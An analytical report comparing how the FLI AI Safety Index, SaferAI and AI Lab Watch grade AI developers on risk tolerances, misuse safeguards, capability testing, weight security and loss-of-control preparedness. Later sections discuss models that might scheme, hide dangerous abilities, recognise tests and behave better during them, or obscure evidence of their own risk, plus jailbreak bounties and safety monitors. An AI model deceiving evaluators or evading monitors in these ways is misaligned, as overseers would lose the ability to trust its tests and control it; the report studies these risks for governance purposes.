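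Risk indicators are also mostly stated in words rather than numbers. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) describes Anthropic's indicators as primarily qualitative. It lists two for each area of risk, each of which triggers stricter safeguards. Other companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help is meaningful. No company scored above 25% for numerical risk thresholds. OpenAI has one of the few numerical examples. A model reaches a threshold for self-improvement if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

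Thresholds for controls are weaker still. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 10% on measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, and the other ten companies scored 0%. No company had set a requirement such as "attackers must succeed less than 1% of the time", which would have earned credit. Thresholds for security against theft are more developed, and Google DeepMind scored 50% for tying its capability thresholds to a published scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND. No company scored above 25% on the argument that the paired thresholds keep risk below the tolerance.

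One of the zeros is debatable. In August 2025 xAI said it would release a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test. This looks like a control indicator, and SaferAI's own glossary gives the percentage of harmful requests refused as an example. Stelling and colleagues instead treated it as a risk indicator whose matching control is not to deploy the model, so xAI received no credit for it under safeguards.

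Another rater could reasonably have given some credit, though perhaps not much. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer, a user who tried 14 versions would have a better than even chance of success. xAI did not explain why 1 in 20 was low enough.

### Why xAI's score fell from 57% to 13%

A company's score for setting a risk tolerance can depend heavily on the grader. A July 2025 sheet published by the Future of Life Institute applies an earlier version of SaferAI's criteria to five companies. The average of three criteria for how fully a company has defined its tolerance makes up 80% of the score. The other 20% is for the process the company used to choose its tolerance, and all five companies got zero on that part.

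| | Anthropic, July 2025 | xAI, July 2025 | xAI, Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance at least described in words | 25% | 90% | 50% |
| Scenario with a probability | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Probability times severity, both in numbers | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 8.3% | 71.7% | 16.7% |
| Score after the 80% weighting | 7% | 57% | 13% |

xAI was far ahead in July, with Meta next at 24%. In Stelling and colleagues' later paper it had lost 44 points. Anthropic had the same three marks both times.

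xAI replaced its framework between the two assessments, so a reader might conclude that it had weakened its tolerance. But the relevant text barely changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) advised xAI to improve its "current draft safety framework", which means that the draft was the version in place that July. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) has the same line about 100 deaths or $1 billion as the August version, with the same undefined "non-trivial risk". Neither version sets a tolerance for loss of control in terms of harm.

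SaferAI's criteria concerned "most" risks in July and "all" risks in the later paper. This change could explain the fall from 90% to 50% on the first criterion, because xAI's line covered weapons and cyberattacks but not loss of control. It cannot explain the falls to zero on the other two criteria. Stelling and colleagues gave those zeros because xAI had not attached a probability to its line, but the draft had not included one either. The first criterion accounts for about 11 of the 44 lost points and the other two for about 33, so roughly a quarter of the drop may come from the new wording. Most of the rest appears to come from stricter grading.

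Other scores support this reading. OpenAI's score for describing its risk thresholds in words fell from 90% to 50%, and Meta's score for describing its risk tolerance fell from 90% to 75%, even though Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis. Their list of scores lowered by Google DeepMind's revisions includes the tolerance score, but the equivalent list for xAI does not.

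Another possible explanation is that the July grader counted the example limits on benchmark scores in xAI's draft towards the tolerance. Most of those limits were gone by August. The July sheet gives no reasons, so an outsider cannot check this.

The 44 points are worth almost 4 points in SaferAI's overall score. Adding them back would raise xAI from 17% to about 21%, just above Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues write that they keep their method fixed so that readers can follow a company over time. But a reader who compared the two assessments on this part of the score would mistake a change in the grading for a change in the company.

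### The case for a numerical limit

Every company that releases a model accepts some risk, whether or not it says how much. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated tolerance sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the accepted risk is reasonable. Since its first ratings, SaferAI has criticized companies for not defining a tolerance. In *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, it listed this among the main deficiencies of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.

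Numerical thresholds also make it easier to see when a developer weakens its safety policy. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for automated AI research partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It later replaced this with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates", which specifies neither the size of the increase nor the baseline years. xAI's draft framework suggested a limit of 30% on Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking challenges. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and that the final framework left them out. xAI had offered the figures only as examples, so it did not break a promise, but nobody could have made this comparison without them.

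Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist on the Index's panel, proposes the most demanding limit. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) quotes him as wanting proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he says is in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. Russell says that the companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and that they can neither justify nor improve those numbers.

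Russell's comparison with reactors is loose. A regulator can set separate limits for damage to a reactor's core and for a large release of radiation, and he does not say which he means. He also compares an annual figure with figures that have no stated period. These problems hardly matter, though, because the gap is so large. A one-in-ten risk spread evenly over 20 years would be about half a percent a year, or roughly 500,000 times his limit.

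Russell's figure looks less extreme when severity is taken into account. If loss of control killed all eight billion people alive, an annual chance of one in a hundred million would mean an average of 80 deaths a year. A society that regulates industrial hazards with far smaller death tolls could defend that figure. The calculation counts only the deaths of people now living, and anyone who gives extra weight to human extinction would want an even lower limit.

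Who should set the limit is a separate question, because most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers and never agreed to the risk. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit "requires inclusive public discourse". One of SaferAI's criteria is whether developers consult the public or regulators about their risk tolerance. Google DeepMind scored 10%, for drawing on research and industry forums, and the other eleven companies scored 0%.

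### Odds without an accident record

The odds of an AI catastrophe are hard to work out because there is no record of past ones. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, 2026, xAI promises to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but says the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are hard to predict. It does not say what probability would be too high. The framework's sections on weapons and cyberattacks no longer mention 100 deaths or $1 billion.

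The objection applies to estimates more than to limits. A company can set a tolerance, the level of risk it will accept, before it has any data, just as a city can decide how much flood risk to accept before an engineer has studied the river. But a limit is of little use without estimates that show whether the company has kept to it.

In the biological example, if the number of groups and each group's chance of success could both be ten times higher or lower than the analysts think, the remaining risk is between 1 in 20 and 1 in 200,000. The tolerance of 1 in 1,000 is within that range. A developer that relied on its central estimate of 1 in 2,000 would release the model. One that insisted on staying below the tolerance even in the worst case would have to stop all but 1 group in 10,000, and showing this by testing would take about 30,000 failed attempts. The same tolerance could therefore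 justify an ordinary release or rule one out for years, depending on how the developer treats its uncertainty.

SaferAI partly anticipates this. For full marks on the final argument, a company must state how confident it is that its thresholds keep the risk below the tolerance. This requirement is sensible and arguably more important than the tolerance itself, because readers given a single figure without a range can't see which part of the estimate is mostly guesswork.

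The risk of misuse is easier to estimate than the risk of loss of control, because only some steps in the estimate are guesses. Researchers can test how much a model helps novices in a laboratory and how often attackers get past its safeguards, and police records give at least a rough idea of how many groups have tried to build mass-casualty weapons.

Engineers can estimate very small probabilities without waiting for accidents by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts. If three barriers each had a 1-in-500 chance of failing in a given year, and failed independently, all three would fail together about once in 125 million years, which would meet Russell's threshold. This method is less reliable for loss of control, because a scheming model might look for weaknesses in every barrier at once. If the barriers can fail for the same reason, multiplying their failure rates understates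 the risk. Stelling and colleagues also warn that AI systems might hide dangerous abilities or get around restrictions, and so undermine the risk management meant to contain them.

False precision already occurs in practice, and it can hide weaknesses that would be obvious in a vaguely worded threshold. In August 2025, xAI set one numerical limit for loss of control, which required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone can check whether a model meets this threshold, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, it is unclear why it is a suitable sign of the risk.

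These problems are a reason to publish the range and assumptions with the numbers, rather than a good reason to avoid numbers. Someone who thinks there are 200 dangerous groups instead of 20 can then redo the calculation.

### Standards from older industries

SaferAI's criteria draw on aviation, nuclear power and finance, but xAI has argued that the fit is poor, contrasting AI with aerospace engineering in its August 2025 framework. It wrote that people use AI models in so many ways that a developer cannot easily anticipate them all, and that outsiders are less likely to spot and report new kinds of abuse because most use is private. The argument has some merit, since an aircraft has one main use and investigators can usually find the wreckage after a crash.

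The strongest reason to hold AI developers to a mature industry's standard early is that they may not get the chance to learn from a catastrophe. AI is also a young industry, and nobody would have expected the first aircraft builders to state the probability of a crash per flight hour. But an early crash killed only the people on board and perhaps a few on the ground, and the next designer could learn from it.

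Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and do not claim that companies could meet all of them today. They concede that low scores may be natural for a young field. They chose the benchmark to show how far companies are from what a high-risk industry would consider standard, and they argue that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same kind of assurance from AI developers.

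This is a good defence of the criteria as a list of gaps, but a weaker defence of the scores as a judgment on companies, because a 0% can mean either that a company neglected something its rivals do or that nobody knows how to do it. To separate the two, Stelling and colleagues calculate what a company would score if it matched the best rival on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance, so most of the missing practices already exist somewhere in the industry, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that includes tolerances and thresholds. They suggest that companies have failed to adopt known governance practices, while the methods for risk analysis may not yet exist.

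The industry's youth does not excuse every score of zero. A company can write down the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept without new methods, even if estimating the actual probability may require them. It can also set a maximum success rate for attackers and test it with existing techniques. The industry's youth is a much better excuse for failing to prove that the risk is below the tolerance.

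Comparisons between company safety frameworks and international risk management standards are still at an early stage. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that compares the two, notes that proposals in this area often do not state explicitly how the two are related.

SaferAI also adopts the older industries' method but not their limits. Russell wants a particular level of safety, whereas most of SaferAI's marks for a tolerance depend on whether the company has stated one, however high. A company that put a number on both probability and severity for every risk would gain about 2.3 points out of 100 from that criterion, even if it tolerated more risk than any nuclear regulator would accept. Only one criterion, worth about 0.9 points, concerns the level itself. Under it, a company whose tolerance is laxer than the norm in other industries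 should justify the difference, for example by weighing costs against benefits. All twelve companies scored 0% on it.

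## Criteria for preventing catastrophic misuse

A developer can argue in two ways that nobody will use its model to cause a catastrophe. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model cannot give an attacker enough help to matter. In a safeguards argument, it accepts that the model might help and tries to show that its protections will keep attackers from getting that help. Raters ask for evidence about both what the model can do, from capability tests and trials with human subjects, and the safeguards that limit who can use it to do harm, such as filters, customer checks and security against theft.

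Until the spring of 2025, companies relied on the argument that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic then said that Claude Opus 4 might substantially help extremists make biological weapons, and by August OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had said much the same about their own models (Stein-Perlman, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*). Each company now had to show that extremists could neither misuse the model on the company's servers nor steal it.

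### What capability tests can rule out

The Future of Life Institute's graders consider whether a company tests its model for dangerous abilities before release. For each danger, their grading sheets list the company's conclusion, its reasons, the tests it ran and its methods. The sheets also record whether the company released the exact version it had tested, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of tests but described the changes.

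Tests can show that a model is safe only if someone has decided what score would be dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) found that companies rarely explained what that score would be. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI said the remaining test was becoming too easy to be useful. Yet the company concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human scores. Neither company said what result would have changed its conclusion.

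The 2026 system cards mix the two arguments, sometimes for the same model.

| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Might help with known weapons, so it needs safeguards; cannot help enough with new ones | About as capable as Opus 4.6; no framework threshold applies |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | "High", so it needs safeguards; below "Critical" | "High", below "Critical" |
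| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Below the threshold and the earlier alert level | Above the alert level, below the threshold |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | High risk without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them | Moderate risk |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Test scores but no risk level | Test scores but no risk level |

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral reported no tests of this kind. Z.ai reported GLM-5's score on a hacking benchmark, but not as part of a risk assessment.

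OpenAI's reasoning has become easier to check since Stein-Perlman's criticism. The company set numerical limits in advance for tests of laboratory work and biological design, and GPT-5.5 scored below them. Anthropic relied more on judgment. Nine biologists and two chemists tested Opus 4.7 and found it good at combining published research but weak at new approaches and overconfident about whether a step would work. They had to guide it heavily to reach a catastrophic scenario, which is reassuring about novices but less so about trained biologists who could provide that guidance.

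Google DeepMind still makes an inability argument about biology. In August 2025 it treated Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as possibly dangerous, but it later placed the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro below even the alert level. The company said the model gives accurate, usable information but does not give complete enough instructions for the critical stages. The grading sheet does not explain the change, which may reflect unusual caution in 2025 or better tests by 2026.

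As models improve, it also gets harder to argue that they lack a dangerous capability, because a test can rule out a danger only while models fail it. Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the Cybench hacking challenges on the first attempt, and Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had nearly exhausted tests of this kind. OpenAI therefore also had GPT-5.5 try to attack well-defended, widely used software, and kept the model below "Critical" because it could not produce a complete working attack by itself.

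SaferAI gives companies credit for promising to repeat the tests on a schedule. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 100% because its framework called for new tests both at fixed intervals and when computing power increased. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

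A model can look harmless because its testers did not try hard enough to elicit its capabilities. Elicitation means drawing out everything the model can do, for example by giving it tools, more time to reason or several attempts. Testers may also use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

The way a test is run can greatly change a model's score. According to Stein-Perlman, a Meta model scored 5% on a set of cyber tests, but 100% when other researchers repeated them with better elicitation. The model was still not dangerous, but Meta's original result was no evidence of that. On Google DeepMind's only test of AI research at the time, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company counted several attempts instead of one.

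The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. How many attempts a tester should allow depends on the attacker's situation. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack has worked and try again if not. Someone following instructions for a pathogen may need weeks to find out that a step was wrong, so a test that counts only the best of many answers could exaggerate the danger.

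In July 2026 the Index's graders could see that OpenAI had allowed GPT-5.5 up to 12 attempts on hacking challenges and Meta up to 30. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reported using tools, as well as models that refused less often. Google DeepMind reported using extra reasoning time, tools and several rounds of prompting. xAI reported only that it had removed safeguards for some tests, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral reported nothing.

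SaferAI checks whether a framework explains why its elicitation methods match what real attackers could do. OpenAI scored 90% for describing several strategies in detail, while Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% because they gave no figures. Five companies scored zero. But a framework can describe good elicitation that testers never carry out, so the system card is better evidence of what testers did.

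### Trials with novices and experts

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people with a task that resembles part of an attack. Researchers give one group the model and another group only the internet, then compare how well they do. The Index's criteria include realistic tasks, suitable participants, published methods and a model without its safety filters. AI Lab Watch's criteria also included uplift experiments.

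None of the nine companies reported a trial of the model that the Index assessed, which one reviewer called "a big threat vector". Anthropic had run two trials with Opus 4.6, including one in which PhD-level experts worked out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since it released GPT-5. Google DeepMind cited preliminary results from a Panoplia Laboratories trial that gave novices access to AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, for physical laboratory work. The trial addresses a weakness of written tests, which measure little of the practical skill that laboratory work requires.

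Trials take time, and companies replace their models every few months, so it may be unreasonable to expect a new trial for each one. If an older model gave novices a lot of help, a more capable successor probably would too, so a fair criterion would accept that result as grounds for safeguards. It would not accept a finding that the older model gave little help as proof that the successor can't help them much, because the successor might still be dangerous.

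### Outside testers

The Index rates developers on whether outsiders tested the model before release and how independent those testers were. Graders look at the testers' ties to the company, their choice of methods, their access and their freedom to publish.

OpenAI disclosed the most. Its testers included SecureBio for biology, Irregular for cyberattacks, and the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks, and some testers used versions without the usual refusals. The British institute also saw unpublished details of the safeguards. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, although some decline, and they need its approval to publish anything about the period before release. Google DeepMind also pays its testers, and it has the final say over how its model cards summarise their work.

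Anthropic named only the British institute as a tester of Opus 4.7 and did not say whether they had financial ties. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and level of access. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) called for companies to disclose more about their biological and chemical tests where their reporting was limited.

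SaferAI's strictest criterion in this area is whether a company promises to let outside testers write their reports independently and without suppression. All twelve companies scored zero. The criterion seems fair, since meeting it requires little of a company and no new science. Testers may have to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, but a company could agree to that exception in advance.

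The Index also gives credit for bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who find flaws. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get past GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five of its biology questions. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour. The Index is inconsistent about Meta. Its summary praises the company's bounties for covering catastrophic risks, but its grading sheet describes them as limited to privacy and security problems.

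### Whether safeguards hold

A company that cannot rule out that its model could give dangerous help has to show that its safeguards work. It can vet and monitor its customers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers.

In 2025 Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their classifiers were hard to defeat, though not a complete argument. Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its safeguards. xAI claimed to have filters for chemical weapons, but its model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scores for preventing misuse were 12% for Anthropic, 5% for OpenAI, 4% for Google DeepMind and zero for the other four companies.

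SaferAI was more generous, but its top score for safeguards against misuse was still only 40%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other companies scored between 10% and 30%. A precise description of the safeguards for every level of danger counts for 60% of the score, and proof that they are sufficient counts for 40%. Each of the top three companies got 50% for description and 25% for proof, which gives 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 = 40.

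The companies lost marks on description because their frameworks were detailed about some levels of danger and vague about others, or listed safeguards that the company "may" use. They lost marks on proof because they promised to test their safeguards but did not show in advance that these would be good enough. A company could also earn the whole score through strong verification by outsiders, but none scored above 25% for that. Under this formula, a perfect description with no proof would score 60%, well above any company's current score. That seems too generous for a safeguards argument, which depends on the protections working.

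The Index has some direct evidence on this point, but it is under Current Harms, not Risk Assessment. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, asks models expert-level virology questions that specialists think a model should refuse. Lower scores are better, so the scores appear to be the share of questions each model answered. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42%, Grok 4.3 44%, GPT-5.5 84% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 99.5%, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's models scored 100%.

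Google DeepMind could reply that its model cannot cause serious harm and so has less need to refuse. OpenAI cannot say this because it treats GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology. It could argue that many of the questions have legitimate uses and that it blocks only the most dangerous answers, or that it catches attackers by monitoring their accounts. A rater would need evidence for those claims. Most of the indicators under Risk Assessment still concern what a model can do, although several leading companies now rely on safeguards.

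### Protecting the weights

Safeguards on a company's servers cannot stop someone who has stolen the model's weights and can run the model elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute calls protecting the weights critical but does not grade companies on it, because they rarely disclose enough for a comparison.

SaferAI grades the security commitments in developers' frameworks, and the scores range from zero to 74%. Amazon scored highest. Its framework gives nearly three pages of detail, including the encryption standards it uses and mathematical methods for checking some of its protections. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 40%, and Meta scored 10%. Naver described no measures and xAI wrote only that its standards were appropriate, so both scored zero.

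These scores do not show whose weights are safest. Strong encryption does little to stop an employee who is allowed to use the decrypted weights, and a company might keep quiet about its defences to avoid helping attackers. Having a trusted outsider verify the defences would solve much of this problem, since the public would not need to see the details. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned any real credit for outside verification, at 25% each.

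Stein-Perlman instead asked who could steal the weights. He used RAND's scale, on which SL5 is the highest level of security. In 2025 he thought SL3 was appropriate, because criminals might steal a model and publish it. He believed Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 but considered that level inadequate, and he guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2. He found xAI's claim to be secure against motivated criminals very implausible.

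Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised cybercrime, but its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The company added this exclusion shortly before the standard took effect. The exclusion is serious because an outside hacker who takes over an employee's account gains the same access.

AI Lab Watch applied a much stricter standard. It rated companies on whether they were preparing to withstand the most capable state hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Google DeepMind scored 5%, Anthropic 3% and the rest zero. Anthropic's 40% from SaferAI is compatible with its 3% from AI Lab Watch, because SaferAI measured how well a policy describes security, while AI Lab Watch measured preparation for the strongest attackers.

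### The July 2026 grades

In July 2026 the Index gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for Risk Assessment. Meta received a D+, xAI received a D-, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai each received an F.

Two reviewers thought OpenAI covered the broadest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of AI research and scheming. Google DeepMind's model cards were less detailed. Meta had expanded its testing but left out manipulation. One reviewer saw "gaping holes" in xAI's work, which used weak elicitation and included no data on AI research. The companies that received an F had published little or nothing to assess.

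Three omissions lowered even the leading companies' ratings. None had run an uplift trial on its current flagship model, almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its tests, and the companies had paid too little attention to risks from models they use internally. One reviewer also objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not explain how they choose which risks to test.

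Anthropic and OpenAI had both received a B in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, while Google DeepMind's grade did not change. It is hard to say whether the two companies' testing got worse, because they had released new models, the panel had gained a member, and graders may expect more as models become more dangerous.

On the grading scale, an A requires excellent, independently reviewed evaluations and "no serious harm potential", and a B requires that serious harms be well controlled. A company that tested its model very well and discovered a serious danger could not get an A, even though finding dangers is the purpose of testing. Separate grades for test quality and remaining danger would be more informative.

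### When anyone can download the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer cannot monitor these users or withdraw the model. Unless safeguards can be made tamper-resistant, only an inability argument can justify such a release. The tests supporting that argument should use a version of the model that testers have retrained to be as harmful as possible.

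DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have published the weights of their leading models without tamper-resistant safeguards. The Index records this in an indicator under Current Harms. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba keep the weights of their best models private, although all except Anthropic have published the weights of weaker ones.

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in 2024 amid a dispute over whether raters should mark companies down simply for releasing models openly. His deployment criteria favoured companies that kept their most powerful models private or ran them on their own servers. A company could also qualify by naming a test result that would lead it to stop publishing weights. One critic objected that the scorecard seemed to penalise open release, which was not clearly harmful at the time.

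Another commenter disagreed with this criticism at first, but agreed after looking more closely. A company with a good policy on when to publish its models could satisfy the opening criterion and still lose marks for not checking customers' identities, which is impossible once people can download the model. He also thought some of the required measures weren't worth adopting for low-risk models, and suggested giving credit for a credible plan to adopt them when models became dangerous.

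Stein-Perlman accepted that the criteria were flawed but doubted that fixing them would change any company's score. The commenter replied that companies should have to demonstrate that they can protect their weights, and that promises of security should not count. By 2025, AI Lab Watch was asking companies to prepare safeguards for models on their own servers "once models are capable of enabling catastrophic harm". This answers the complaint about harmless models, but it does not cover what a company should show before publishing a dangerous model's weights.

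The critics were right that openness alone is a poor measure of danger. A better criterion would be whether the developer had shown that its model could not give serious help to an attacker even with its refusals removed. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai published no such evidence, so their failing grades for Risk Assessment do not depend on a dislike of open models.

Open models also affect how much harm safeguards on other models can prevent. Stein-Perlman points out that a company only has to prevent its model from adding to the help people can already get from open, stolen or poorly protected models. If open models catch up with a private model, the private model's safeguards will prevent less harm, however well they work.

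### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. According to the Index, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across almost every major operating system and browser. It could also write working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

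Anthropic could not argue that Mythos lacked dangerous capabilities, and it chose one of the strongest safeguards available, keeping the model from the public. Existing criteria give it little credit for this. SaferAI scores only written frameworks, and the version it assessed dates from May 2025. According to the Index's grading sheet, no decision under Anthropic's framework applied to Opus 4.7's cyber risk. If the same was true of Mythos, Anthropic restricted the model by its own judgment rather than under an if-then rule, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision and cannot count on the company to repeat it.

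The restriction also made theft more important, because a list of approved organisations does not stop someone who steals the weights or takes over an approved user's account. To judge the safeguard, a rater would need to know how Anthropic chose the organisations, what it monitored and how well it protected the model. The Index does not grade protection of the weights, and its Risk Assessment sheet for Anthropic covers Opus 4.7, a weaker model whose hacking ability Anthropic had experimented with reducing during training.

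Anthropic tried a different safeguard when it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on June 9. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Within days, the US Commerce Department cited national security and ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Access returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so Anthropic's C+ does not cover Fable 5's safeguards either.

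## Criteria for preventing loss of control

A developer can test its safeguards against misuse by hiring people to attack them and counting how often they succeed. Raters have no agreed test of this kind for loss of control. They need to know what a model would do if it had a chance to cause serious harm and nobody could stop it, but a developer can't safely create that situation. Raters therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as a developer's plans, its safety research and how it monitors its own models.

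### Why good behaviour in tests proves little

Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests. If its real work resembles the tests, the developer can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million tasks. A more serious problem is that the real work may not resemble the tests. If the model can recognize tests and behaves better during them, another 100,000 tests will not show how it behaves otherwise.

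Tests for misuse have a similar weakness, since a model might hide what it knows about biology. But a tester can play the part of a person attempting misuse, whereas with loss of control the possible adversary is the model itself. A model could also help produce the evidence used to judge its own safety. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic expects AI systems to do "much of the research and analysis that underpins risk assessment", and acknowledges that they may be capable of deception and of obscuring evidence.

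Protections against loss of control are also less mature. Companies already use filters and customer checks against misuse, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly describe research directions for loss of control. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" that its models are safe but gave no road map for developing it. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" without saying which ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that this lack of detail may reflect reasonable uncertainty, because nobody has yet established which protections work.

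### Three ways to score the danger

The Future of Life Institute has the broadest criteria, with four indicators in a domain called Existential Safety. The first two are whether the company has published a strategy for keeping future AI systems under control, and whether it monitors and restricts the models its own staff use. Companies get no credit for general statements about monitoring, or for research on monitoring unless they say they have applied the results or plan to. The other two indicators are the company's published safety research and its support for outside researchers through mentoring, money or unusually deep access to models.

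AI Lab Watch had a narrower category for scheming, based on the assumption that prevention might fail. Stein-Perlman wrote that models already showed signs that they would sometimes scheme if they were more capable. He thought a company that could not reliably prevent this should prepare to catch some scheming models and to safely use models that might be scheming, especially internally. He scored safety research separately.

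SaferAI's criteria concern assurance processes, which give positive evidence that a model with dangerous capabilities will not cause harm. Stelling and colleagues give the examples of examining a model's internal workings for signs of deception, measuring its tendency to misbehave, and proving some of its properties mathematically. They give 40% of the score for credible plans to develop such processes, 40% for evidence that the processes would be good enough, and 20% for stating the assumptions behind the processes.

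| Company | Existential Safety grade, July 2026 | AI Lab Watch on scheming, July 2025 | SaferAI on assurance processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | 3% | 14% |
| OpenAI | D+ | 2% | 30% |
| Google DeepMind | D | 8% | 22% |
| Meta | F | 2% | 8% |
| xAI | F | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | F | 2% | Not assessed |
| Alibaba, Mistral, Z.ai | F | Not assessed | Not assessed |
| Microsoft | Not assessed | 2% | 5% |

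The summary of the Index lists C- as the highest grade for Existential Safety, but the highest grade in its table is D+. Even a D+ is a slight improvement, because in December 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that no company had scored above a D in this domain for two editions in a row.

SaferAI's median score across twelve companies was 6%, its lowest for any group of protections. All three raters found the companies badly prepared, but they ranked the leaders differently. Google DeepMind came first in AI Lab Watch's scheming category, second on SaferAI's assurance processes and third in the Index. The raters assessed different documents at different dates, so these rankings are not strictly comparable. For instance, SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

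The raters also weight the subject very differently. Scheming made up 21% of AI Lab Watch's total score, while assurance processes make up less than 4% of SaferAI's. Despite its weight, scheming did little to separate companies on AI Lab Watch, because the best and worst scores for it were only 6 points apart, or about 1.3 points in the total.

### What the low scores contain

Companies graded F are in quite different positions. Meta has added loss of control to its framework, with two scenarios in which important controls fail. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta also lists wider concerns, such as models that copy themselves and people who lose skills by relying on AI, but makes no binding commitment to test for them. Meta promises to publish a description of how each frontier model should behave and to report how well the model follows it. The description will cover accepting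 shutdown and not seeking power by coercion.

Z.ai told the institute that it has an unpublished internal strategy, and that it logs what its staff's models do and analyses the logs for abnormal activity. DeepSeek and Mistral have published neither a strategy nor a monitoring plan. Z.ai, DeepSeek, Mistral and Meta all received an F. This fits the grading scale, on which an F means no credible strategy, but the letter alone doesn't show Meta's progress.

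The leading companies have done more about monitoring. OpenAI has published how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Anthropic has promised to keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development work. But it lists some stricter measures, including usage rules that would bind everyone up to the chief executive, only as recommendations for the whole industry, so an outsider can't hold Anthropic to them.

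SaferAI's 30% score for OpenAI needs a closer look. OpenAI lists five things that should be true of a model before the company relies on it, such as that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously in ways that risk severe harm. Stelling and colleagues gave the list 50% as evidence that OpenAI's assurance processes would be good enough, although they describe the items as goals for behaviour rather than measurable thresholds. They also gave it 50% under a separate criterion on thresholds for assurance. Outsiders can use the list to see what OpenAI would have to prove, but it is not evidence that OpenAI can prove it.

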